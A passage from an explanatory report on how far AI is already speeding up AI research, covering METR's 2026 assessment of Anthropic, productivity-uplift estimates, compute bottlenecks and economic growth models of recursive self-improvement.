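Still, the data measure what agents finish alone. An agent that gets stuck after three hours and needs one hint counts as a failure in the November figures, even though it may have saved its user most of a day. Naam's numbers are therefore better evidence of how far AI is from doing research without people than of how much it helps researchers now.

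### Agents on open-ended research

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, from July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the complete research questions from two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering themselves. The papers' original authors assessed the agents' work on both questions and rejected it. A further run on one of the papers, with GPT-5.6 Sol, had much the same result.

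The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not have looked up the answers. The judges knew the questions unusually well, but they may have favoured their own way of answering them. Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate, and companies have since released stronger models. Still, the study separates two skills that most benchmarks combine, since the agents could build and run whatever the research needed but did not produce good enough research.

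METR found something similar with a task that has a clear score. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024 they have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, in 82 documented steps. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports METR's estimate that each further 1% gain in speed took people about 16 hours of work and cost roughly $2,500. METR then gave six AI models a recent record to start from and up to $10,000 to spend per attempt.

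The best two, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, achieved gains of about 1% and 1.5%. At METR's estimate of human costs, people would have achieved about 4% for $10,000. Careful checking showed that the apparent gains from GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 were noise. METR calls the budget at which people and AI do equally well the "expenditure horizon". AI is the cheaper choice only below that budget. The six models' horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300.

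The maintainer of the speedrun thought the project could in principle use about 70% of the AI's ideas, though many were not very original. He particularly praised one low-level optimisation by GPT-5.5. These results are directly relevant to Patel's picture of a system that tests thousands of modest ideas and keeps the ones that help, because the agents found usable ideas but ran out of worthwhile ones sooner than people did. METR considers its figure for human costs very uncertain, and most of the human time went into ideas that failed.

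Newer models do make a difference when a person works with them. In METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud randomly assigned participants to use either Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours of working time to make the same training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The random assignment makes this better evidence than workers' own estimates of their productivity. But AI does best at well-defined, easily scored tasks like this one, and the study didn't compare either model with working unaided.

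The forecasts depend on how quickly the harder skills improve. *AI Takeoff*, a LessWrong post by ronbodkin (2026), adapts the AI Futures Project's approach by splitting research taste into two skills. One is judging whether a result from a small experiment will hold at full scale, which researchers can check by running the larger experiment. The other is judging whether a better score means a better model, which is much harder to check. If both skills improve at the rate the AI Futures Project assumes for research taste as a whole, the forecast date for top-expert-dominating AI is June 2027. If the second improves at one-sixth of that rate, the date moves to February 2029. The slower rate is assumed rather than measured, but it delays the forecast by 20 months even with no change in how fast AI improves on tasks that a computer can score.

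## How much AI is already speeding up AI research

AI can speed up research long before it can do research alone, so the low success rates of unaided agents don't show how much it is already speeding up work at AI companies. Labour uplift is how many times more productive AI makes its users, while acceleration of progress is how many times faster capabilities improve than in an earlier period. In autumn 2026, staff at Anthropic estimated their own uplift at about 12, and METR estimated the company's acceleration at about 2. These estimates could both be right because they measure different things.

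### METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic

METR's staff worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Mowshowitz writes that the company gave them information including benchmark scores for unreleased models, sample tasks, records of training compute, counts of the code its teams wrote, and its spending on running agents. They also interviewed about 15 key employees. The two people at Anthropic who knew most about measuring acceleration met often with METR's staff, collected data for them and commented on their analysis. Anthropic turned down a few requests for information it considered too sensitive.

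Anthropic finished training three of the unreleased models between July and October, according to The Indian Express. These models were especially useful because they showed how fast the company was moving during the assessment.

METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access to their models and the computing to run them. Anthropic invited METR to participate, supplied the data and could redact anything not already public. METR kept the right to publish its overall conclusions about risk and to disclose whether those conclusions relied on redacted material.

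METR's full report ran to about 100 pages. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from the public version. A German reprint of that version, uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, includes METR's warning that much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. Publishing the full report would let others check METR's reasoning, but might not end the argument.

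### A steeper line of test scores

The main evidence that Anthropic left in is its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (AECI). METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before it (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). On these benchmarks, Anthropic made as much progress in the past year as in the two years from October 2023 to October 2025, according to a passage from METR's report quoted in La Nación's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026).

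Rodriguez illustrates two years of earlier progress with Claude, which in late 2023 was a chatbot that could not look at a photo or search the internet. By late 2025, Anthropic said Claude could work alone for more than 30 hours and build a workplace messaging app. An equal rise on the index may not change what a model can do as visibly, but the comparison gives some sense of how large the rise is.

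Anthropic had already reported a smaller acceleration. About six weeks earlier, its technical report for Claude Opus 5.5 had put the speed-up at 1.5 or more, and the one for Haiku 5.5 put it at 1.7. According to Infobae, METR's figure is higher because it includes the newest unreleased models. Mowshowitz thinks those models' scores also rule out the argument, still possible with public models alone, that Claude Mythos was a single large jump and the pace was otherwise unchanged.

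METR repeated the analysis with different statistical methods and benchmarks, and with certain models left out. Rodriguez reports that almost every version still gave a roughly twofold speed-up. A single odd test or model is therefore unlikely to have produced the result, although every version relied on Anthropic's benchmark scores and on only about a year of data after the change.

METR's overall judgement also drew on interviews and on the evidence that Anthropic redacted. Most of the staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they disagreed among themselves and would not have been surprised if the true speedup were 1.3x or 3x. They had previously thought a large acceleration unlikely. Each improvement tends to be harder to find than the last, and much of AI's progress comes from growth in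 compute, so other inputs would have to grow a great deal to double the overall pace.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

A steeper line does not show that AI caused the change. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, and steady compute growth alone can't explain the steeper slope.

According to Rodriguez, hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration, but METR did not think these could explain why it lasted. METR thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's share has grown since. Its best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026.

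Readers can see only some of the evidence for that guess. The line steepens at about the time when Claude became good enough to write code alone for hours. That timing is suggestive, but anything else that changed at Anthropic that autumn would fit it equally well. An Anthropic researcher also told METR that colleagues had found very promising directions because "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". This account explains how AI could speed up work but doesn't measure the speedup.

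AI's own contribution is 80% of the increase in pace, not 80% of the whole new pace. If the old pace is 1 and the new pace is 1.9, the increase is 0.9, and 80% of that is 0.72. AI alone would therefore have raised the pace to 1.72, which is where the AI Futures Project's figure of about 1.7 comes from. Everything else contributed the other 0.18. If the causes multiply instead of adding, AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.9 to the power of 0.8, or 1.67.

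The two inputs cover different periods, however. The 1.9 is an average over the year since October 2025, while the 80% applies to the end of that year. METR estimates a pace of about 2 for October 2026 itself, which would give 1.8 from AI alone. METR was also more willing to commit to "a majority" than to 80%. If AI caused only just over half of the 0.9, it raised the pace to about 1.5.

### Why 12 times the productivity is not 12 times the progress

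The figure of 12 is an average of employees' own estimates. A few months earlier, with Mythos 5, staff had reported about half that. METR considered the informal polls behind these figures very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and a gain for one person is not the same as speeding up the whole company.

People may overestimate how much time AI saves them by counting work they would never have done without it. Suppose a researcher uses AI to make ten charts of an experiment's results because each takes only a minute. Without AI, she would have spent an afternoon making the one chart that mattered. If she counts all ten, she will estimate that AI saved her ten afternoons, but it saved her only about one, because she would not have made the other nine charts.

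Even if the figure of 12 were accurate, research would not speed up by the same factor, because researchers also need compute for experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) asks whether cognitive labour and research compute are gross complements, meaning inputs that cannot easily replace each other. If they are, a huge increase in labour without more compute achieves much less than its size suggests.

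In Cotra's model, the labour required is the square of the desired speed-up, so 12 times the labour would make software improve roughly 3.5 times as fast.

But software supplies only part of AI's progress. By Genewein and colleagues' figures, algorithms improve threefold a year and compute grows 3.75-fold. Benchmark indexes tend to rise by a similar amount each time effective compute doubles, so the two contributions have to be compared on a logarithmic scale, where software accounts for about 45% of the total. If software progress speeds up 3.5-fold and compute growth does not change, overall progress becomes 0.45 × 3.5 + 0.55, or about 2.1 times as fast.

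A true uplift of 12 would therefore roughly double the pace of progress. Running the same calculation backwards from each of METR's figures gives the corresponding uplift, if AI caused 80% of the acceleration.

| Pace of progress compared with before | Pace with AI's contribution alone | Labour uplift this requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 (bottom of METR's range) | 1.24 | 2.3 |
| 1.9 (rise in AECI scores) | 1.72 | 6.7 |
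| 3 (top of METR's range) | 2.6 | 20 |

In the middle row, the staff overestimated their productivity by a little less than a factor of two. The calculation does not account for faster research using up the easy ideas sooner. Including this effect would raise all three uplifts and bring the middle one closer to the 12 that staff reported and to Cotra's estimate of about 10. METR staff had earlier considered an uplift of more than 2 plausible for Anthropic's researchers, which is consistent with every row.

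The results change a lot if compute limits research more tightly than Cotra assumes. If we replace her formula with the harmonic mean of labour and compute, for example, extra labour alone can't more than double the speed of research. Twelve times the labour then makes research about 1.8 times as fast and overall progress only about 1.4 times as fast. In that case, AI could hardly have contributed as much as METR thinks unless Anthropic's researchers also had much more compute for their experiments.

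### Whether Anthropic was catching up

According to Rodriguez, the strongest objection to the 1.9 figure came from Toby Ord. Mythos came from a much bigger training run, and bigger runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. When Ord allows for that jump, progress is only about 1.4 times as fast as before. AI's contribution would then be 1.32, which on the assumptions above requires a labour uplift of about 3. If Ord is right, METR could still be right about the long-run growth of training compute, because a company can increase its compute in a few large steps and still have the same average growth.

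Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that the test scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, just the only part of the analysis that Anthropic had not redacted. METR said the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. That is a reasonable defence of METR, but it doesn't help anyone outside Anthropic choose between 1.4 and 1.9.

Anthropic's acceleration also looks smaller when its models are compared with other companies' models than when they are compared with its own earlier ones. METR thought Anthropic might have been catching up. A company that starts behind can adopt methods its rivals have already found, so for a while it can improve faster than they do without any help from AI. OpenAI's data fit that explanation, because a similar measure rose only a little faster than before. METR also suggested that rivals had tuned their models more closely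 to the tests, which would make Anthropic's progress look smaller than it was. Rodriguez reports that the economist Karthik Tadepalli checked the comparison with public data, expecting to cast doubt on METR's result, but was convinced by it.

Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Growth accelerated largely because Anthropic, which had been growing tenfold a year compared with OpenAI's three- or fourfold, came to make up more of the total. Todd left open whether Anthropic could keep growing tenfold a year once it accounted for most of the revenue. It is similarly uncertain whether Anthropic's capabilities can keep improving at their previous rate, since it now has few rivals left to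 learn from.

METR also acknowledged that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make its 2026 progress look faster by comparison. If a more typical earlier pace would have been 25% higher, the 1.9 would fall to about 1.5.

### The limits of well-specified tasks

METR's estimate covers tasks that a computer or a language model can grade automatically. METR was less sure how far the acceleration extended to messier work, where people disagree about what counts as a good result. If companies train their models mainly on automatically graded tasks, scores on those tasks would rise faster than the models' general usefulness.

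Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but writes for himself in Hyperdimensional, suspects that human researchers usually specify the tasks, in pursuit of goals that managers have set. He distinguishes "weak recursion", in which a technology is an important input in making better versions of itself, from "strong recursion", in which the technology plans and carries out the development of its successor. Examples of weak recursion include iron tools that helped people make more iron and railways that carried materials for more railways. Ball regards METR's report as good evidence that weak recursion is happening on a large and growing scale at Anthropic, but he sees almost no evidence of strong recursion.

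METR's findings mostly support that distinction, since staff said that AI still sped up the work mainly as an assistant. But Anthropic's researchers also described significant "signs of life", according to ETV Bharat, and METR took these to mean that AI might soon make major contributions to training on its own. Ball's argument concerns how close the company is to autonomous AI development, and it does not reduce METR's estimate, because weak recursion would be enough to double the pace of progress.

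The index may also miss some progress. METR noted that AI's mathematics scores had not started rising much faster, even while AI was solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. It also warned that some growth rates had risen again recently, an increase that a full-year average would understate.

### The part that money played

METR ruled out only the growth rate of training compute as the cause. Ball objects that Anthropic also pays for computing to run its models, which it uses to write software, design experiments, produce training data and analyse results. Every leading AI company has increased this use enormously since METR's baseline period. The sceptics he cites, including David Holtz of OpenAI and Seb Krier of Google DeepMind, pointed to Anthropic's spending and complained of a lack of empirical rigour, largely because of the redactions.

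This explanation overlaps with METR's. When Anthropic runs thousands of agents, it is both using AI to do research and spending a lot of money. The resulting extra progress could count as part of METR's 80% or as the product of a larger budget. A forecast depends on how much of that progress would remain if the budget stopped growing, but METR's public text doesn't include an estimate.

Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that each unit of progress has become more expensive, which is also compatible with a doubling in the pace of progress. Suppose a company gains 10 points on an index in a year when it spends $1 billion, and 20 points the next year on $4 billion. Its yearly progress has doubled, even though returns on spending have diminished and each point costs $200 million instead of $100 million.

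Rising costs make faster progress weaker evidence of a self-sustaining process. If AI were making research much more efficient, each unit of progress might cost less, unless the remaining improvements were getting harder at least as quickly. METR had the information it needed to examine this, including the history of Anthropic's spending on agents and its training compute, but Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the possible bottlenecks. METR could not confidently rule out a bottleneck taking effect within 12 months, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed data.

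### Anthropic's own reports

METR had been checking Anthropic's public statements about acceleration for some time. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's February 2026 risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how staff used its models. METR thought the results were weak evidence about the overall risk because of the survey's sample size, framing, and how finely its questions distinguished between answers. METR's own earlier research had also shown that it is hard to get accurate answers to such questions. METR added that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI would speed up research substantially before it could automate all of it.

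In its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2". METR read both the public report and a private version, and calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private numbers. Anthropic's statement was literally correct, but a reader could have taken it to mean a much lower figure. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

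The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets its threshold at a doubling. The confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so test scores cannot establish whether the company is above or below that threshold. The policy's ratio uses the company's best sustained earlier rate, so it would be lower than 1.9 if Anthropic was unusually slow in METR's baseline period.

Sam McCandlish, who oversees Anthropic's safety policy, defended the redactions in his response. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing exactly what drove the speed-up could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would make the dangers worse. The argument has some merit, since any rival would value a method that doubles the pace of research. But accepting it means that the company with the strongest commercial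 interest in the result decides how much of the evidence other people can see.

McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stood under its policy and what new security measures it was taking. Anthropic had earlier said that it might soon reach the threshold. According to Rodriguez, it has since said in the latest version of its filing for a public share offering that it has crossed the threshold, judging by its current pace and what it expects from its next models. Anthropic said only that it was evaluating the implications.

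### What the companies measure themselves

Anthropic also publishes an R&D Automation Index, which rates its research by how much of the work Claude does. By this measure, Claude "led" 26% of the research in August. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic's own models made the ratings, as the company acknowledges.

This share can explain only a little of the acceleration. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and people did the remaining 74% at their old speed, research would take 74% as long and so go 1.35 times as fast. To produce the middle row of the table above, AI has to make software research go about 2.6 times as fast. Most of the benefit must therefore come from AI helping people with the work they still lead, which agrees with what staff told METR. A further rise in the index would also matter less if the work Claude leads is less important than the rest.

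OpenAI's claim in September to have built an automated "research intern" describes the system's ability, not how much it speeds up research. Such a system could save people a lot of time without speeding up progress much, for instance if experiments were already waiting for compute. The claim therefore neither confirms nor contradicts METR's estimate for Anthropic, and the two companies' figures can't be used to rank them.

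### Trials with developers

A randomised trial avoids some of these problems by comparing people who have AI with people who don't. METR ran the best-known one in early 2025. It recruited 16 experienced developers working on open-source projects they knew well, and randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI. The developers expected AI to shorten the work by 24%, and afterwards believed it had saved them 20%. But tasks took 19% longer with AI, according to METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025).

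METR also gave an AI agent a small set of the same tasks. The agent's code often passed every automatic test but very rarely passed human review. Experienced maintainers care about documentation, style and how new code fits with the rest of a project, and automatic tests check little of that.

METR called the result a snapshot of early-2025 tools in one setting, and it is a poor guide to what AI can do for programmers at the end of 2026, but it does show that self-reports can be wrong. The developers thought AI had made them 1.25 times as fast, when they had actually worked about 0.84 times as fast as they would have without it, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff overestimated by the same factor, their true uplift would be about 8 instead of 12, which is close to the 6.7 in the table. But nobody knows whether people misjudge a large benefit by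 the same factor as a small loss.

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) gives newer data on how AI speeds up software developers. Trials that measure this speedup become harder to run as the tools improve. Developers who depend on AI may decline to take part if they must do half their tasks without it, or may hold back the tasks where they would miss it most. The results then understate how useful AI is, because they leave out the people and tasks that would benefit most.

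Studies can avoid this problem by giving everybody AI and varying only the model. In METR's pilot study of a fixed research task, people with Fable 5 worked 1.8 times as fast as those with Opus 4.6. That gain is almost as large as the doubling that Anthropic's staff reported between Mythos 5 and the company's newest internal model. The staff may therefore be better at judging how quickly AI is becoming more useful than how much it helps in total, at least for well-defined work with a clear score.

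## Whether faster research would keep getting faster

METR estimates that the pace of progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled. The pace could stay at its new level, rise further as better AI does more of the research, or fall back as good ideas run out. Most of the recent work on which of these will happen adapts a growth model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995.

### The growth model

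The model tracks the efficiency of AI software, which doubles when a developer can train an equally capable AI system with half the compute. More research effort makes efficiency grow faster. But researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so the same effort achieves less as efficiency rises.

With *A* for software efficiency and *R* for research effort, the growth rate of *A* is proportional to

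*R*<sup>λ</sup> × *A*<sup>−β</sup>

The exponent λ measures how well extra effort works in parallel. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. If λ is 0.6, progress becomes only about 1.5 times as fast, because some researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, each doubling of efficiency cuts the growth rate that a fixed staff can achieve by about 30%.

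A company with a fixed human staff would therefore always slow down. Companies have avoided this partly by hiring. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that staff at leading developers grew two- to threefold a year. If AI did all the research, growth would no longer depend on hiring. Doubling software efficiency would let a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so *R* would rise in proportion to *A*. The growth rate would then be proportional to *A*<sup>λ−β</sup>, which rises with *A* only if λ is larger than β. Researchers usually write this condition as a ratio, *r* = λ/β, and progress accelerates if *r* is above 1.

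Suppose that λ is 0.6 and that the first doubling of efficiency after full automation takes four months. The outcome then depends on β.

| | β = 0.5 | β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| *r* | 1.2 | 0.75 |
| Length of each doubling compared with the last | 93% | 115% |
| Length of the tenth doubling | 2.1 months | 14 months |
| Doublings within five years | no limit | 8 |

In the first case the doublings take 4 months, 3.7 months, 3.5 months and so on. Infinitely many of them would take only 4 / (1 − 0.933), or about 60 months, at which point the equation gives an infinite efficiency, which no real system could reach. The acceleration is slow at first, since the pace takes 30 months to double and about 54 to rise tenfold. By month 54 the software would have to be ten billion times as efficient as at the start.

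Progress slows in the second case, but eight doublings would still make software more than 250 times as efficient within five years. An *r* below 1 therefore rules out an explosion from software alone, but not several years of rapid change.

### Estimates of *r*

Ideas get harder to find in most fields. In computer hardware, farming and drug development, keeping up the same rate of progress has taken more and more researchers. AI research would have to do better than these fields for *r* to exceed 1 with software alone.

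In an assessment published in September 2026, Chan and 21 co-authors say they think faster research might keep getting faster. They rely on estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who used historical data from three subfields of AI research and found central values of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% intervals are wide, at about 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, and only the last excludes values below 1.

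Averaging the central estimates gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. Chan and colleagues assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months and calculate that the pace would rise tenfold in about 17 months, so that a year's progress at today's pace would take five weeks. Software would have to become about 370 times as efficient in that time, far less than the ten-billion-fold gain in the first example.

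The estimate of λ, 1.40, is suspiciously high, though. In Jones's model λ should be at most 1, because researchers get in each other's way, but a value of 1.40 implies that doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast. One possible reason is that compute was growing at the same time as the research staff, so the estimates attribute gains from more chips to researchers. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this could bias *r* upward. Even if *r* is right, the speed also depends on λ. With the same *r* but λ = 0.6, a tenfold rise would take about three years instead of a year and a half.

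The length of the first doubling matters just as much. If algorithms improve threefold a year, which is one widely used estimate, the first doubling takes 7.6 months and the tenfold rise takes 29 months.

Chan and colleagues also discuss problems with the data. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting people who had published in each subfield, which may leave out useful work in neighbouring fields or include people who contributed little. Their measure of software covers the efficiency of training, but the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how efficiently it can run a trained model. The estimates mostly leave out improvements made after the first stage of training, which would make *r* too low. They also count researchers without accounting for differences in ability, although a brilliant researcher might achieve things that no number of mediocre ones could.

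Economists have mainly tested such models on technologies that improve by a few per cent a year. Applying them to growth of several hundred per cent a year is a large extrapolation. The estimates make an *r* above 1 plausible, but two of the three are also compatible with progress that fades.

### Whether thinking can replace experiments

Full automation could also increase research effort suddenly, before any feedback begins. Chan and colleagues base their figure of millions of AI researchers on the roughly 10 trillion tokens a day that OpenAI has the computing power to generate. They divide this by the about 500,000 tokens that agents produced on research tasks lasting up to eight hours. The result is 20 million, with a range of 2 million to 200 million.

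If research effort rose a thousandfold and λ were 0.6, progress would immediately become 63 times as fast. According to the compute objection, though, most of the new researchers would have to wait for chips to test their ideas.

The strength of this objection depends on how easily thinking can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is below 1, extra labour can multiply research effort by at most 2<sup>σ/(1−σ)</sup>, assuming that labour and compute matter equally at the start and the supply of compute stays fixed.

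| σ | Largest possible increase in research effort |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2-fold |
| 0.67 | 4-fold |
| 0.8 | 16-fold |
| 0.9 | 512-fold |
| 1 or more | no limit |

So the objection can be decisive or almost irrelevant, depending on a number that would be hard to measure precisely even with good data. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate this number from changes in the relative price of researchers and chips. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

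Whether research keeps accelerating depends heavily on how large experiments have to be. Better software lets researchers run each experiment with less computing power, but it also makes frontier models more powerful. If researchers can trust only experiments that keep pace with those models, each one takes the same share of the company's chips as before, so greater efficiency doesn't let the company run more of them. Chan and colleagues write that the limited data suggest an explosion driven by software alone would be impossible under those conditions.

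They also give reasons to doubt that experiments have to grow like this. Researchers already use scaling laws to predict the results of large training runs from very small ones, and automated researchers might find better ways to do this. They might also design more efficient experiments, favour methods that need less compute, or make some improvements by reasoning alone.

How companies use their chips gives some evidence for each side. In 2024, about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute went to experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model, so experiments are clearly a major input. But in July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used by coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. That share may still be small, but a company that thought chips for experiments were its only real constraint would have little reason to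 increase it so much.

As a cheap way to learn more, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. If doubling either one barely helped but doubling both helped a lot, the objection would be strong. They would prefer an experiment in which a company randomly gave its teams different amounts of labour and compute, but that would be expensive.

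A shortage of compute for the final training run could also hold progress back. One study that Cunningham and colleagues cite found that algorithms for the first stage of training improved 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. In an appendix, they describe an extreme version of this pattern, in which new algorithms add nothing once they are too advanced for the available training compute. Automated researchers could then make one large improvement but would have to wait for more chips before making the next. Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, guesses that the actual effect is small.

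Data is a similar constraint. Chan and colleagues expect that after 2028 the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. AI research can partly avoid this problem because agents can learn from their own experiments.

### Tasks that AI cannot do

Compute matters even if AI can do every research task. If a few tasks still need people, those people could become the bottleneck instead. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a training process with two parts that each use half the compute, where AI improves only one. Even if AI cut that part's compute to zero, overall efficiency would only double. Progress would have a "growth spurt" that ended unless AI learned to improve the other part too.

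AI will probably help most with work it can check easily, such as making existing models run faster, but the gains from some of that work are limited. If a program already uses 50% of a chip's potential, nobody can make it more than twice as fast on that chip.

In work that Chan and colleagues describe, Davidson and three economists modelled the automation of both software and hardware research. They found that automating both fast enough could in principle produce an explosion, even though some tasks remained hard to automate. The finding is theoretical because nobody has good data on which tasks will resist automation or for how long. Such an explosion would also require AI to speed up chip development.

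*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, considers effects beyond AI companies. If firms used the resulting AI throughout the economy, it could speed up the development of other technologies and the production of ordinary goods. This could pay for more chips and so speed up AI further, but a feedback loop through factories and power stations would run much more slowly than one inside a software company.

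### The time needed to train a successor

Jones's model treats improvement as continuous, but AI researchers can't use a better AI model until somebody has built it. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, examines how this delay affects the mathematics. He calls the length of one cycle of the feedback loop the generation time.

An idea from Solomonoff's early work shows why it matters whether faster research would keep getting faster. Suppose computers take two years to double in speed, and AI researchers running on them do all the work needed for the next doubling. Once the computers are twice as fast, the researchers are too, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that takes six months. Infinitely many doublings fit into four years, but only because each takes half as long as the last.

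Ord proves that growth can reach infinity on a finite date only if generation times shrink towards zero quickly enough. The gain from each generation doesn't have to increase. If generation times have a minimum, growth remains finite at any finite date, however large the gain from each generation.

Retraining time makes a large difference even in a simple example. Suppose an AI's capability starts at 1 and each generation adds the square of the current level. If each generation takes three months, capability goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42 and then 1,806 after a year. In the continuous version of the same rule, it reaches infinity after three months. Retraining time therefore prevents capability from reaching infinity in a finite time in this example, but still allows extremely fast growth.

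Developers can shorten the delay by continuing to improve a model after its main training run, or by using more efficient algorithms to reach a given ability with less training. Davidson and Daniel Eth have explored AI that repeatedly speeds up the training of its successor. Ord doubts that the speedups could continue indefinitely. An agent can take only seconds to rewrite the software that manages its work, but such changes affect only a small part of what makes it good at research. Chan and colleagues say there is no direct evidence on how much these delays would slow progress.

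Ord thinks a plausible explosion would have several phases. AI would first drive generation times down, so growth would get faster and faster. Once those times reached their minimum, growth would continue at a high but steady percentage rate. Eventually capability would approach some limit and level off. He adds that even a constant tenfold speed-up would produce ten years of progress each year and could be very dangerous.

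His paper also defines *r* differently, as 1 + λ − β instead of the more usual λ/β. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, his *r* is 1.1 and the usual one is 1.2. Both are above 1 in exactly the same cases, but their values are not interchangeable.

### Physical limits

On a fixed set of chips, software efficiency would eventually approach the best the hardware allows, and *r* would fall below 1. Genewein and colleagues expect growth to follow an S-shaped curve for this reason.

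As a rough comparison, algorithms for training a model to the level of GPT-2, an early language model, became about 700 times as efficient between 2019 and 2026, by one measure that Cunningham and colleagues use. The 370-fold gain in Chan and colleagues' calculation is smaller, and although it would have to come on top of the earlier gains, it is much easier to believe than a ten-billion-fold gain. Physical limits are therefore a serious objection if *r* is only slightly above 1, but a weaker one if *r* is near the middle of the published estimates.

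The limit could also be what developers can teach models. Ord points out that even unlimited compute might not make current methods work in fields where computers can't score the answers. Efficiency could then rise sharply while some important abilities barely improved.

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish acceleration in narrow capabilities from acceleration in broad ones. AI needs only narrow skills to improve its own algorithms, so progress on those skills could accelerate while progress on most other work does not. They think narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term. It might bring rapid advances in mathematics and software but slow progress in less orderly fields. It could also spread to broad capabilities, for example if a system trying to raise its test scores discovered how to learn from far fewer examples.

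### Whether the loop was strong enough in 2026

The estimates above describe what would happen after full automation. Cunningham and colleagues asked whether the feedback was already strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration while people still did much of the research. They define this as acceleration that would continue without growth in outside inputs such as human staff and training compute. It is a weaker condition than an intelligence explosion, which they define as capabilities reaching infinity in a finite time.

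Their test is the product of three quantities:

1. how much software improves when research effort increases,
2. how much research effort increases when AI gets better,
3. how much better AI gets when software improves.

The loop sustains itself if the product exceeds 1.

For the first quantity, they used a value of 1, because software efficiency and research effort had both been growing about threefold a year. For the third, they used the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), on which one extra point corresponds to roughly 15% more effective compute. AI progress can therefore sustain itself if each extra point raises research productivity by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so adopting it would have had to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive to meet this threshold.

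They estimated the actual return at about 9% per point. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped programmers at all. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold uplift from Claude Mythos Preview. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and spreading a fourfold gain evenly over those points gives 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so the true return may have been lower.

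They concluded that the loop was probably not self-sustaining, but they thought it was getting stronger because recent models had added much more to research productivity than early ones. The average return over 16 points could be lower than the return on the last few. In their September assessment, Chan and colleagues cited this work and judged that newer systems were probably approaching the threshold.

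The threshold is at least as uncertain as the 9%. The first quantity in the test has the same form as *r*, and setting it to 1 is cautious compared with Ho and Whitfill's estimates. Using their highest central value, 1.9, would lower the threshold to about 8%, just below the 9% return. This comparison is rough because the papers don't measure research effort in quite the same way. The threshold would instead rise to about 23% if spending on agents has made research effort grow fivefold a year while software efficiency only triples, because each improvement would then take more effort than assumed.

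In a July note (METR, 2026), Whitfill and Tom Cunningham of METR called the calibration "very loose" and meant it as a first draft. They did not find the evidence for any one bottleneck overwhelming and could not rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

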